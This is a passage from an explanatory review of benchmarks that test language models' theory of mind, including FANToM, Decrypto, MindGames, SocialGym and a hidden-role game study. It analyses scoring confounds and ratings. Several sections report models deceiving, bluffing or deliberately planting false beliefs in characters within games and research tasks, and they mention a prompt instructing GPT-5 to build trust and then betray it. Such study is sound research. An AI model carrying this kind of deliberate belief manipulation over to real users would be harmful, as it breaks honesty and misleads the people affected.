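All four models still scored below the 87.5% that people scored in 2023, but that figure is based on only 32 sets, with 28 counted as correct. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference between people and GPT-5.5 runs from 7 to 34 points. People are probably still ahead, but the samples are too small to estimate the gap precisely.

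The models' scores may also be too high. FANToM has been public since 2023, so current models may have trained on it. Training on FANToM raised the share of sets Flan-T5-XL got right from 0.1% to 53.7%, even though the test conversations were about topics it hadn't trained on. Someone would need to test models on newly written conversations to find out how much of the improvement since 2023 is real.

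The models made several kinds of mistakes in the retest. Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes made the error that FANToM was built to catch. In one conversation, a man described how volunteering in Ecuador had changed his priorities, and Claude counted another man as knowing the story even though he arrived after it was told. GPT-5.5 often left people off its lists unless the conversation proved that they had been listening. In one case it left out a participant who had been present when someone replied directly to the remark in question. This looks more like a stricter standard for what counts as knowing than a failure to track beliefs. It also helps explain why the models did much better when choosing between two options than when making lists, whereas people did about equally well at both.

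A few questions are faulty. In one conversation, Elena leaves, then Nina comes in and says she's back. Collin greets her as Elena. The official answer is that Collin thinks Nina doesn't know about his family's New Year tradition, which he described while Elena was there. The model answered that Collin thinks she does know, which is sensible if he has mistaken her for Elena. Under whole-set scoring, a model marked wrong on one question like this fails the entire set.

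### A game of secret hints

FANToM's characters never react to the model, and the model has nothing to gain from understanding them. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) instead has models play Decrypto, a popular board game about passing coded messages. In the benchmark's version, Alice and Bob are teammates, and Eve tries to intercept their messages.

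Alice and Bob share four secret keywords, numbered 1 to 4. Each turn, Alice receives a code of three different digits and gives one hint for each digit. Bob and Eve hear the hints and separately guess the code, which everyone then sees. Eve wins if Bob guesses wrong twice or if she guesses right twice. Alice and Bob win if they last eight turns.

In one example, the keywords are (1) condition, (2) task, (3) issue and (4) device. The first code is 3-1-4, and Alice's hints are "problem", "pristine" and "iphone". Bob guesses the code correctly. Eve has no useful information, so she has about a 1 in 24 chance, and she guesses 2-1-3. She now knows which digit each hint belonged to.

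The next code is 3-4-1, and Alice's hints are "github", "xbox" and "shampoo". Bob works out that programmers report issues on GitHub, that an Xbox is a device, and that shampoo goes with conditioner. Eve guesses 2-4-1, getting the last two digits right. She links Xbox to iPhone because both are gadgets, and shampoo to "pristine", but she doesn't link GitHub to "problem". If Alice had said "trouble" instead of "github", Eve would probably have intercepted the code.

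Alice therefore has to consider what Bob will understand and what Eve has been able to learn. Bob also has a reason to think about Eve. Lupu and colleagues express this with a standard model of how listeners interpret speakers:

P_Bob(code | hints) ∝ P_literal(code | hints)^(λβ) × (1 − P_Eve(code | hints))^(λε).

Here P_literal is how well a code fits the meaning of the hints, and P_Eve is the probability that Eve would guess it. The value of λ reflects how carefully Alice chooses her hints, while β and ε reflect how harmful a misunderstanding or an interception would be on this turn.

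Suppose two of the keywords are "star" and "jazz" and the hint is "fusion", which fits both. Eve has learned from earlier hints that the digit for "jazz" has to do with music, so she would guess the code 60% of the time if Alice meant "jazz" and 10% of the time if Alice meant "star". With λ, β and ε all set to 1, Bob should give "star" a probability of 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.4), or 69%, because a careful Alice would have avoided such an obvious hint for "jazz". This is second-order theory of mind, since Bob is reasoning about what Alice thinks Eve will think.

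The designers chose Decrypto because it demands little besides theory of mind that is hard for language models. Players don't do arithmetic, navigate a map or track moving objects, and associating words is close to what language models learn in training. Even Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, could follow the rules. The 680 keywords allow over 8.8 billion possible sets of four, so memorising games helps little. Lupu and colleagues tested 625 combinations of prompts on two models and found that the wording had little effect on how long games lasted.

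Doing well in the game doesn't necessarily show good theory of mind. Lupu and colleagues wrote two simple programs that choose and interpret hints using a table of word similarities. When these programs played as Alice and Bob, they outperformed every team of language models. Two players with the same table seem not to need theory of mind, although the designers describe them as having it perfectly. When the programs had to interpret hints from people, they lost all ten games. How long a team survives therefore depends heavily on whether its members associate words in the same way.

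Pairs of people won four of ten games against Llama 3.1-70B as Eve and lasted 6.9 turns on average. The researchers then replayed these games with the same human hints but a model in Bob's place. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking came closest to the human Bobs, winning 17% of the time and lasting 6.6 turns. GPT-4o won 3% and lasted 5.2 turns. The replays put the models at some disadvantage, because a human Alice could adjust her next hint if she saw her partner misunderstand one, but the recorded hints were fixed.

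One of the models, ExploreToM-8B, was a version of Llama 3.1-8B that other researchers had trained further on theory-of-mind questions. This training did not help it in the game. As Bob, it lasted 2.5 turns, compared with 3.0 for the original model.

### Three abilities

Lupu and colleagues also stopped the game to ask the players questions based on two experiments with children. In one, the Smarties task, a child opens a Smarties box and finds pencils. The experimenter then asks what the child thought was in the box before opening it, and what another child would think is in it. Young children often answer "pencils" to both questions.

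In Decrypto, Eve plays the child. The researchers asked her to guess the four keywords. In a separate prompt, they revealed the keywords and asked what she had thought they were, which tests *representational change*, the ability to recognise that her own belief has changed. In a third, they revealed the keywords and asked what a second interceptor would think they were, which tests *false belief*. They used only turns on which her first guess was wrong. Eve passes the weak version of each test if she names anything other than the true keywords, and the strong version only if she repeats her first guess exactly.

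The other experiment tests *perspective taking*. It follows Jean Piaget's three-mountain problem, in which a child has to say what a model landscape looks like from someone else's seat. Alice gives hints and then has to predict Eve's guess.

Most models did well on the weak tests, where Llama 3.1-70B, from 2024, scored slightly higher than o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two newer models that reason at length before answering. No model scored above 10% on the strong tests. In perspective taking, every model except Llama predicted that Eve would intercept the code on nearly every turn, but she did so about 52% of the time. Lupu and colleagues concluded that newer reasoning models were significantly worse at these tasks than an older one. Their lay summary of *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, compares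 the models' gaps to those of children under five.

### Had the newer models become worse?

The strong tests require more than the Smarties task. A child only has to name what is on the box, and also remembers having expected Smarties, while Eve has to reproduce four exact words. The researchers gave the three prompts independently, so she has no record of her earlier guess and has to reconstruct what she would have said. Her answer about the second interceptor is even harder to judge, because another player could reasonably guess different words. Nobody gave these tests to people, so a score below 10% may not be unusual.

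The perspective-taking result depends partly on the scoring. Alice has to name the single code she expects Eve to guess. Suppose Eve has a 40% chance of guessing the right code and a 10% chance of guessing each of six wrong ones. Her most likely guess is the right code, so an Alice who understood her perfectly would predict an interception. An Alice who does this on every turn will seem to expect interceptions 100% of the time, although Eve intercepts only about half the time.

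Llama predicted more realistically how often Eve would succeed, but the other models predicted her actual guesses more accurately. Whether Llama was better at perspective taking depends on which of these matters more. Asking Alice for the probability that Eve will guess correctly would have avoided the problem.

The models' written reasoning is better evidence of a real failure. In one game, the keywords were "hill", "library", "material" and "marriage". Eve could only guess at random on the first turn, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed the keywords among the things she knew. In the same situation, o1 also reasoned as though Eve could see them, and it still predicted that she would find the code when the prompt stressed that she did not know the keywords. Llama noted that her guess would probably be random. These are only a few transcripts, but Claude's and o1's errors are hard to explain except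 as mistakes about what Eve knew.

Lupu and colleagues suspect the cause is that companies train reasoning models by rewarding them for reaching definite answers to problems that have one. A model trained this way might turn "she can't know" into a specific code. If so, it might be able to track what Eve knows but tend not to conclude that a question has no good answer. The researchers haven't tested this idea, but a simple test would be to offer "Eve can only guess at random" as one of the answers.

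A single older model is also weak evidence of a decline over time. Llama 3.1-70B comes from a different company than o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and differs from them in much more than age. Comparing successive models from one company, or the same model before and after reasoning training, would be more informative. By late 2026, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are old too, and we can't infer from their results how current models would do.

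### Giving Olivia a false belief

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can cause someone to hold a particular belief, rather than just answer questions about what someone believes. Models are given a goal and can move people and objects between rooms. In one example, Olivia must end up in the cafeteria, believing that the laptop is in the break room when it is really in reception. The model can solve this by bringing Olivia and the laptop into the break room, sending Olivia to the cafeteria, and only then moving the laptop to reception. Harder goals involve beliefs about other people's beliefs, or combine several of these puzzles.

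The study had 120 goals, each in five settings such as a hospital and a wedding reception, making 600 tasks. In 440 of them, the model had to produce at least one false belief. Each task also had a question version, in which the model read a story in which the goal had already been achieved and answered questions about who believed what. It passed only if every answer was right. The table gives the results for the false-belief tasks, leaving out two older models that almost never succeeded when they had to act.

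| | Answered all the questions | Achieved the goal | Achieved it when its answers were right | Achieved it when an answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1% | 33.6% | 35.7% | 22.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9% | 36.4% | 37.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 47.5% | 51.5% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5 | 76.8% | 79.5% | 81.7% | 72.5% |
| People | not tested | 54.8% | | |

The model that was best at answering questions was the worst at acting, and vice versa. Within each of these four models, passing the question version of a task was also only weakly correlated with passing the acting version (0.05 to 0.17). GPT-5, for example, achieved the goal in 72.5% of the tasks whose questions it got wrong, not much below its rate on the others. Large gaps between a model's two pass rates limit how high some of these correlations could go, but GPT-5 passed the two versions about equally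 often, and its correlation is still only 0.10.

Gemini answered well and acted badly, possibly because acting also takes planning and requires all parts of a goal to hold at the same time. An agent may hide the laptop successfully and then fail by sending Olivia back through the wrong room. So the result doesn't necessarily mean that answering and acting require different kinds of theory of mind.

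GPT-5's opposite pattern is harder to explain. One possible explanation is that an agent can choose the simplest route to a goal, whereas the question version may follow a convoluted story to the same result. Slater and colleagues suggest that training models to act as agents may also have made them better at tasks in that format.

An agent could do quite well by following a recipe. To give someone a false belief about where an object is, the agent lets them see it, sends them away, and moves it. This is easy because the characters go wherever the agent sends them and believe only what they have observed. One control would replace the people with cameras, so that the agent had to make a room's most recent photograph out of date. If a model did equally well with cameras, its success with Olivia would mostly reflect planning.

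The human score also depended on the interface. People did unexpectedly badly in a text-only pilot, so the researchers gave the 40 participants a screen where they could drag characters between rooms. Participants also had to pass two practice tasks first. GPT-5 did better than the participants, but it worked in text, which suits a language model better than it suits people.

Slater and colleagues found that the models' success varied more between settings than people's did, which would fit Ullman's finding that irrelevant details can change a model's answer. Across all the models, the wedding reception was clearly harder than the government building, though the underlying goals were the same. The evidence is weaker for GPT-5 alone, because the variance in its success rate was 0.0022 and chance could produce roughly 0.001 with 120 tasks in each setting.

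### Answering, predicting and acting

Juneja and colleagues distinguish *literal* theory of mind, which is answering direct questions about beliefs, from *functional* theory of mind, which is acting well on beliefs that nobody asks about. Predicting what another player will do, as Alice does in Decrypto, is between the two. Alice is still answering a question, but her prediction is right if it matches Eve's actual guess, so there is no official answer to dispute as there was with Collin and Nina.

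Tests based on questions, predictions and actions are each prone to different errors. Questions are easy to control, but a model may have seen them before or may interpret "know" more strictly than the test's designers intended. Predictions are harder to memorise, but a model can name someone's most likely guess without knowing how likely it is. Success in acting is useful in itself, but it can come from following a fixed procedure, and failure can come from poor planning. These differences alone can explain why a model passes one kind of test and fails another, even if its grasp of other people's beliefs is the same in both.

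A more direct comparison would use the same events for the task and the questions. After moving the laptop, a model could be asked to predict where Olivia will look for it and then to state where she thinks it is. If it sent her out of the room at the right moment but wrongly answered "in reception", it was probably following a set procedure. If it failed the task but answered correctly, the problem was more likely planning. The questions at the end of EnactToM's tasks come close to this, but they cover what an agent's partners know rather than false beliefs that it has deliberately given them. Whole tests can also be compared across many models, as He and colleagues later did with FANToM and the games in SocialGym.

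## MindGames: four games and an audit of what their rankings measure

In Decrypto, models play with and against other models, all chosen by one research group. MindGames, a competition at the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, let anyone enter an agent. Seventy-six teams submitted 944 agents, which played 29,571 games. According to NeurIPS's *The MindGames Challenge*, the competition was meant to test abilities such as modelling beliefs, detecting deception and coordinating under uncertainty. But in *MINDGAMES*, the organisers and participants later audited the results and concluded that some rankings depended heavily on whether agents could make legal moves.

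Most of the games took place on an open ladder, where teams could keep revising their agents. In October and November 2025 the organisers reset the ratings and ran a final stage of 4,264 games. There were two divisions, one for open models with up to 9 billion parameters and one for any model.

### What each game asks of a player

All four games run on an open-source platform that Guertler, Cheng and colleagues introduced in *TextArena* (2025). The agent reads a description of the situation and replies in text. It receives a reward only at the end of the game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

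Colonel Blotto is meant to test opponent modelling. Two players secretly and simultaneously divide 20 troops each among three fields. Whoever sends more troops to a field takes it, and whoever takes two fields wins the round. The player who wins more of the nine rounds wins the game. The players can't talk, but they see each other's choices after every round. If an opponent keeps playing 7-7-6, an agent that notices can play 8-8-4 and take two fields every time.

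The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma is about trust and betrayal. In each of five rounds, three players exchange messages, then each decides separately whether to cooperate with or defect against each of the others. In each pair, both players get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The player or players with the highest total win.

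Only the ranking counts, so a single betrayal can decide the game, and an agent has to judge whom to trust and for how long. If everyone cooperates until the last round and one player then defects against both others, that player gets 10 points in the round and the others get 3 each. But defecting all the time is risky, because the other two can cooperate with each other and defect against the constant defector, who then gets 2 points a round while they get 4 each.

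Codenames tests cooperation when partners can say very little. Two teams, each with a spymaster and an operative, share a board of 25 words. The spymaster knows which words belong to which team and gives a one-word clue with a number, and the operative guesses the words. In one game, the clue "metal 3" led an operative to correctly pick "brass" and "plant". The first team to find all its words wins, but a team that picks the "assassin" word loses immediately. As in Decrypto, giving a good clue requires predicting how a partner will interpret it.

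Secret Mafia tests deception and the ability to detect it. Two of the six players are mafia and know each other. The other four, a doctor, a detective and two ordinary villagers, know only their own roles. At night the mafia choose a victim, the doctor protects someone and the detective investigates someone. By day everyone talks and votes to eliminate a suspect. The village wins by eliminating both mafia, and the mafia win once they equal or outnumber the other players.

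The games separate these skills only loosely. Guertler and colleagues tag Secret Mafia with theory of mind, memory, bluffing, persuasion and adaptability. They estimate each of an agent's skills from its ratings in all the games tagged with that skill, so a bad result in Secret Mafia lowers all five estimates, whatever the cause.

### From wins to ratings

The organisers rated agents with TrueSkill, a system that Herbrich, Minka and Graepel presented in *TrueSkill* and Microsoft used to match players on its Xbox Live service. TrueSkill represents what is known about a player's skill as a bell curve with mean μ, the rating, and standard deviation σ, the uncertainty. New players start with μ = 25 and σ = 25/3. A player's performance varies from game to game around their skill, with standard deviation β, and the better performance wins. The probability that player 1 beats player 2 is then

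P(1 beats 2) = Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(2β² + σ₁² + σ₂²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. After each game the system moves the ratings to make the result less surprising. If one new player beats another, the winner goes from 25 to about 29.2 and the loser drops to 20.8. Beating a player with a much lower rating changes little.

In team games, TrueSkill adds up the members' performances. *The Evaluation of Rating Systems in Online Free-for-All Games* (2020) criticises this for ignoring how teammates interact. Adding up performances also suits Mafia badly because the sides are unequal in size. Four new villagers have a combined rating of 100 and two new mafia have 50. With the standard settings, TrueSkill would therefore give the village a 98.6% chance of winning, but in MindGames the mafia had the advantage.

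This may explain why the best Mafia agent in the division open to any model won 82.7% of its games but had a rating of only 13.9, well below where new players start. If the system keeps predicting that the larger team will win and that team keeps losing, ratings will fall until team size no longer matters much. However, the platform uses a modified version of TrueSkill, and TextArena's *How We Calculate TrueSkill* doesn't give the formula for teams.

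### A vote in the wrong format

TrueSkill uses only the result of a game, so a clever win counts the same as a win because the opponent made an illegal move. The penalty for illegal moves also varies widely across the four games.

| Game | Final-stage games with an error | What happens after an illegal move |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0% | The game replaces it with "cooperate" |
| Colonel Blotto | 8.5% | Two in a row lose the game |
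| Codenames | 38.6% | An illegal clue loses the game at once |
| Secret Mafia | 50.3% | Two in a row during a vote eliminate the player; the game corrects mistakes by the doctor or detective |

Agents may have broken the rules in the Prisoner's Dilemma despite the zero recorded for that game. An agent that tries to defect but garbles its reply will cooperate instead, and the other agents may take it for a trusting partner. The released logs contain the original replies, so researchers could count how often this happened.

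Suppose that in a game of Mafia, Ana and Ben are the mafia, Cleo is the detective, Dev is the doctor, and Eva and Finn are ordinary villagers. On the first night the mafia kill Eva, and Cleo investigates Ana. The next day Cleo announces that Ana is mafia. Ana calls her a liar, but Dev and Finn believe Cleo, and the three of them have enough votes to eliminate Ana. But Finn writes "I vote for Ana" instead of putting her number in square brackets. He makes the same mistake on his second try and is eliminated. That leaves the two mafia against Cleo and Dev, and the mafia win.

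Ana and Ben each get +1, although the village had caught Ana. Cleo gets −1 even though she found a mafia member and convinced everyone she needed to. If all six players were new, standard TrueSkill would raise Ana's and Ben's ratings by about 7.7 points and lower the other four players' ratings by the same amount. If Ben had made Finn's mistake, the village would have been rid of a mafia member it had never suspected.

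Finn's mistake may not have been a social one, since a human player would have understood his vote. The program couldn't parse it, and replies like that made up about 80% of the Mafia failures in the final stage. An agent that votes for somebody who is already dead has arguably made a social mistake, because it has lost track of the interaction, and Kovač and colleagues counted following the rules of an interaction as a social skill.

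### How many wins were gifts?

In the small-model division, the winning Mafia agent, by the team RLGaming, made an error in only 4 of its 130 games. At least one other player made an error in 129 of them, and 61 ended because of such an error. Games that ended this way lasted under three turns on average, instead of the normal 8 to 12, which left little time for deception or deduction. Much of the problem came from one agent, by the team Order of the Phoenix, which made errors in 111 of its 132 games.

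*MINDGAMES* calls this an error-survival confound and concludes that it dominated the Mafia ranking. That is plausible, but the audit doesn't show how many wins came from other players' errors. RLGaming's agent won 95 games. If it won all 61 that ended in another player's error, it won only 34 of the other 69, or about half. But some of those errors may have been made by its teammates and made it lose. The released data should make it possible to answer the question by comparing each agent's win rate in games that ended in another player's error with its win rate in the rest.

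Avoiding errors can't fully explain the ranking either. The third-place agent, from the team Odyssean, made no errors and won 46.2% of its games, while the second-place agent made errors in ten games and won 64.4%.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how well the team In2AI's small-model agent did at Codenames when nobody gave an illegal clue. Of its 69 games, 4 ended with its own illegal clue, 34 with one the audit attributes to an opponent, and 31 without one. These categories cover every game, so the 34 must include illegal clues by In2AI's own partner. Only spymasters give clues. When In2AI's agent was a spymaster, the only other spymaster was an opponent, and when it was an operative, its partner and an opponent both gave clues. About two thirds of the 34 illegal clues should therefore have come from the opposing team, giving In2AI about 23 wins and 11 losses in those games.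 It won 39 games in all, which leaves about 16 wins in the 31 games without an illegal clue. In2AI may have been no better than average at Codenames except that it seldom gave an illegal clue.

Errors mattered much less in Colonel Blotto for the top three small-model agents, which made no fatal errors in 446 games and gained only six wins from other agents' errors. But the fourth agent, by the team Corleone, won 73 of its 183 games, 71 of them by forfeit. Those forfeits seem to have come from a single opponent, Odyssean's Blotto agent, which forfeited 77 of its 79 games. Beating Odyssean added little to Corleone's TrueSkill rating because Odyssean's own rating fell to 5.5, and Corleone finished on 17.4 despite winning 40% of its games.

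### When the measures disagree

TrueSkill and win rate can rank agents differently. In the any-model Mafia division, an agent called awu_v1 won 77.4% of its games and had a rating of −0.1, while one by the team CerebrAI won 66.0% and had a rating of 4.7. Some of this difference is intended, since a win over a strong opponent should count for more. But winning is also easier for agents assigned to the mafia, and unless the rating properly accounts for roles, an agent can gain or lose points because of the role it was randomly assigned. SocialGym later addressed this by rating each role separately.

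The ratings are also uncertain. The top two small-model Mafia agents had ratings of 27.2 and 23.8, each with a standard deviation of 2.8. If these figures are right, there is about a one-in-five chance that the second agent is better.

Ratings also cannot be compared between divisions. In2AI entered the same trained model in both, possibly with different settings, and its Blotto rating was 36.8 against small models and 44.5 in the any-model division, where the opponents were generally stronger.

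The organisers suggest that other competitions read a high rank as robustness to other players' failures if more than about 30% of games contain an error and those games typically end before half their normal length. Mafia clearly meets both conditions. This rule of thumb is useful as a warning, but it would not have flagged Corleone's Blotto record because it applies to a game as a whole rather than to each agent.

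### What the winning agents had in common

Many of the best entries added something around the language model to keep it within the rules. STARS, which came second among the small models in the three-game track, had its agent write and run short programs to calculate Blotto allocations and check Codenames clues. Its Codenames agent still ended 17 of 69 games with an illegal clue, possibly because the program compared clues only with the assassin and the opposing team's words, while the rules forbid every word on the board.

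Avoiding illegal moves can by itself raise an agent's win rate, as a separate experiment shows. Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026), in *AutoHarness*, noted that illegal moves accounted for 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in a chess competition. They had the model write a program that rejected its own illegal moves, then tested it in 16 two-player games from TextArena. With the program, Flash won 56.3% of games against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and lost 38.2%. It won 64.8% of games against Flash without the program. The program did not improve the model's understanding of its opponents, so a higher ranking would not have reflected better social skill. The experiment left out games with free-form text, including Mafia and Codenames, where errors caused the most trouble in MindGames.

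Keeping track of the game is harder to classify. RLGaming built its any-model Mafia agent in stages and measured the win rate after each. The basic agent won 52% of its games. Adding a summary of who was alive, what had happened and which moves were legal raised this to 62%. Having the agent also estimate each player's role and plan accordingly raised it to 70%, and advice drawn from its past games raised it to 78%. The first ten points came from keeping track of the game, while the next eight may well reflect better reasoning about other players. Across all the stages, the agent's win rate as a villager rose from 16% to 60%, but as mafia it was already winning about nine games in ten.

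Such additions don't always help. When RLGaming gave its small-model Mafia agent a memory and a running list of suspected roles, the agent's win rate fell from 25.0% to 16.7%. It rose to 45.0% only after the team trained the model on games played by a stronger model. The small model may have had trouble using the notes, so the drop is weak evidence about whether tracking other players' roles is useful.

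The any-model Mafia winner, Revac_8, provides the strongest evidence of an improved social skill. Arya, Anish and Ranjan (2026) describe the agent in *Revac*. It records who accuses and defends whom, then chooses a tone, such as aggressive or withdrawn, before speaking. They consider the choice of tone arguably their most important addition. An earlier version without it won 62.4% of its 85 games in the same division, while Revac_8 won 82.7% of its 52. A gap this large would rarely arise by chance alone, but the two versions may have faced different opponents and errors.

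Their own test can't settle this because it doesn't measure persuasion. In each of 13 difficult situations, the agent has to identify the players' roles and explain its reasoning. With GPT-5-mini, Revac_8 scored 0.80 and the earlier version 0.66, but with two other models Revac_8 scored slightly lower. A more direct test would have the agent make the same accusation in different tones and count the votes it gains. Even then, a tone that persuades language models might not persuade people.

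### An 8-billion-parameter model ahead of GPT-5

The most surprising result came from the three-game track. In2AI trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning, and it finished first in the any-model division with a score of 38.0. RLGaming's entry, which used GPT-5 with instructions for each game, scored 37.1. The score is the average of an agent's three ratings:

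| | Colonel Blotto | Prisoner's Dilemma | Codenames | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In2AI (Qwen3-8B, trained) | 44.5 | 39.5 | 29.9 | 38.0 |
| RLGaming (GPT-5, prompted) | 46.0 | 34.9 | 30.4 | 37.1 |

GPT-5 had the higher rating in two of the three games, and In2AI came out ahead on average because of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The difference in the averages is smaller than its uncertainty of about 1.2 points. In2AI also entered many versions of its model, and the best of many similar entries will usually have had some luck. The result is good evidence that training can bring a small model level with a much larger one in these games, but weak evidence that the small model was better.

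In2AI's agent may have become better at judging whom to trust, since its training opponents included GPT-5 and other strong models with a range of personalities. It may also have learned a routine that works on most language models, such as cooperating until near the end and then defecting. RLGaming wrote this idea into its prompt, telling GPT-5 to build trust and betray it later, so much of the social insight came from the people who wrote the prompt. Testing agents with partners that retaliate, forgive or betray first would help to distinguish judgement from routine, especially if the agents didn't know which round was the last.

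RLGaming's own small model learned too simple a routine. It tended to defect all the time and won 1.9% of its Prisoner's Dilemma games, as we would expect if the other two players often cooperated with each other.

### Blotto without language

Another team, GB, trained a network of only 6.8 million parameters to play Blotto. The network doesn't use language, although two language models suggested moves during its training. It won 78.4% of the 1,000 games that the team ran itself, and 55.6% of its games in a separate evaluation against language-model opponents.

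A player without language can still model an opponent, and this network had a component that adjusted to the other player's recent behaviour. But strong play doesn't require modelling the opponent. In a zero-sum game like Blotto, a player who chooses allocations at random in the proportions given by game theory will at least break even on average against anyone.

People don't always adapt to their opponents in Blotto either. *Not Yet* (Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026) reports three tournaments in which over 200 people divided 100 campaign trips among nine states. They played only one another in the first tournament, a few language models' strategies as well in the second, and equal numbers of human and model strategies in the third. They hardly changed their strategies, yet people took all top ten places in the second tournament, and the same allocation won the first two tournaments.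 However, they had to submit a single allocation in advance, so they couldn't learn from an opponent's moves as a MindGames agent can over nine rounds.

Researchers could easily check whether an agent uses that chance by having a scripted opponent play 7-7-6 for four rounds and then switch to another pattern. An agent that models its opponent should begin to win, do worse at the switch and then recover. One that ignores its opponent would not show these changes, a difference that can't be seen from the win rate alone.

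### Opponents that don't change

The organisers' remedy is MG-Ref, a frozen set of reference opponents. They chose three agents for the three-game track and four for Mafia, all from the small-model division, for their high ratings and few errors. A new agent plays 198 games against them on a fixed schedule that balances seats and roles. Only the new agent's rating changes, and the results list its errors separately from those of other players.

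This should make forfeits considerably less common in Mafia, because Order of the Phoenix's agent is gone. The four references forfeited 4% of their games on average, so with five of them in each game, roughly 20% of games might still end in a forfeit. In the competition, 47% of the games RLGaming's agent played ended that way.

Codenames will probably improve much less. The three references gave an illegal clue in 6%, 9% and 25% of their games. If each takes one of the other three seats and errs as often as before, about 39% of games will end with an illegal clue even if the new agent never gives one, the same rate as in the final stage. A program that rejected illegal clues and required another would work better, since it can easily check whether a clue contains a word on the board.

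The samples are also small. With 30 games of Blotto, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of plus or minus 18 percentage points. A strong new model might also beat all the references, and the test couldn't then distinguish it from an even stronger one. Because the references are public and never change, a team could train an agent to exploit the way they play.

Listing errors separately helps show when an agent won because another player failed, but not which skill won the other games. An agent that wins a game of Mafia without errors may have detected a lie, told a convincing one or followed a majority that happened to be right. To find out, the organisers could privately ask each player before every vote who it thinks the mafia are. They could then compare its answers with the true roles and its vote, and check whether its speech changed the other players' answers.

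## SocialGym: 22 games under one protocol

A MindGames rating measures a team's whole entry, not just its language model. SocialGym (He et al.) gave ten models the same plain instructions and had them play 22 games, so differences in the results come from the models. Illegal moves also matter less, because the games could use about 95% of the models' replies as written. Since the same models play every game, researchers can check whether their ranking changes from game to game, and whether a game's results match those of other tests of the same skill.

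### Five families of games

| Family | Games | What players do |
|---|---|---|
| Normal-form | Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken, Battle of the Sexes, Stag Hunt, Minority Game, Rock-Paper-Scissors | Choose moves at the same time and score according to a fixed table |
| Economic | Public Goods, Centipede, Bargaining, Bohnanza | Share, trade or divide resources |
| Bluffing | Liar's Dice, Skull, Coup, Sheriff of Nottingham | Hide cards, dice or goods and bluff about them |
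| Hidden-role | Werewolves, Resistance, Spyfall, Chameleon, Undercover, Insider | Find the members of a secret side, or avoid being found |
| Social strategy | Survivor, Dead Last | Form alliances and vote each other out, with no hidden information |

He and colleagues group the games into families by their rules and also tag each game with skills. Of the 18 games that count towards the ratings, 11 have the theory-of-mind tag and 10 have the deception tag. Eight have both, so the ratings for theory of mind and deception are based largely on the same results.

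*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a finer way to label games. For Game Arena, a platform where language models play each other, 15 AI researchers from outside the team rated ten games from 0 to 5 on six skills, including social and mental-state reasoning. The raters agreed fairly well, but their ratings describe what people think a game demands, and a model may find another way to win.

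### From results to Elo

The tournament had 4,588 episodes. In the hidden-role games, one model played everyone on one side and a second model played everyone on the other. Each pair of models played each game six times, with their positions swapped in three of them.

He and colleagues turned the results into Elo ratings, a scale that comes from chess. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the predicted probability that A beats B is

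P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A lead of 200 points means winning about 76% of the time. Chess ratings change after every game, but He and colleagues fitted all the ratings at once to best explain all the results, so the order of the games makes no difference.

The formula compares two players at a time, but most of the games have more than two. In a free-for-all, the researchers compared every pair of players from different models and counted the higher scorer as the winner. In a team game, they compared each player with each member of the opposing team. A game of Werewolves has two werewolves and four villagers, so it produces eight comparisons, all won by the same side. The published confidence intervals treat these as eight independent results, so they are probably too narrow.

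Hidden-role games make up 43% of the competitive episodes and could dominate the overall ranking. Plomecka and colleagues avoid this problem in Game Arena by giving every game the same total weight. SocialGym's ranking hardly changed when He and colleagues took a similar approach and gave the five family ratings equal weight (a correlation of 0.96).

The ratings exclude four games about cooperation and coordination. For these games, He and colleagues report how often a model outscored players from other models, which they acknowledge doesn't measure joint success. In Stag Hunt, players do best if they all hunt the stag together, but then they tie, and a tie doesn't count as a win. Gemma3-4B and Qwen3-4B both scored 0%, which could mean that they cooperated perfectly or that they kept hunting the stag after everyone else had given up.

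### Small models, old models and newer ones

GPT-5-mini came first with an overall rating of 1122, followed by GPT-4o with 1066. The others were GPT-4o-mini and seven open Gemma and Qwen models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest, came last with 922. All ten were small or old by the time He and colleagues published these results in November 2026, so the ranking is weak evidence about the best current models.

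Patel (2026), in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, tested newer models on a different hidden-role game, running 386 games of Blood on the Clocktower. It is a more elaborate relative of Werewolf in which every role has its own special ability. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did best. It finished about 430 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, which means it would win about 92% of their games. In SocialGym's hidden-role games, first and last place are only about 280 points apart. The comparison is rough because the two scales come from different games, but seven months of progress seems to have made a large difference.

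One game shows what the better play looks like. GPT-6 Astra was playing the evil team. The team's leader, the Demon, was pretending to be an Investigator, a good character who learns who might be evil. A teammate suggested that the Demon accuse him, since his power didn't depend on his staying alive. The villagers executed the teammate, and another player confirmed that he had been evil. The Demon became the most trusted player, and the evil team won.

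That plan depends on predicting what the villagers will conclude from true information. But as in SocialGym, every member of a team was a copy of the same model. The simple programs in Decrypto showed how well two partners can do just by processing information the same way, so a team of different models might not coordinate as well.

As in MindGames, a rating depends on who else is playing. *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* reports a Werewolf tournament in which GPT-5 came first and GPT-OSS last. The organisers invited only models that already played reasonably well, and they warn that finishing last in such a group doesn't mean a model is bad.

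### First place for the model that came last

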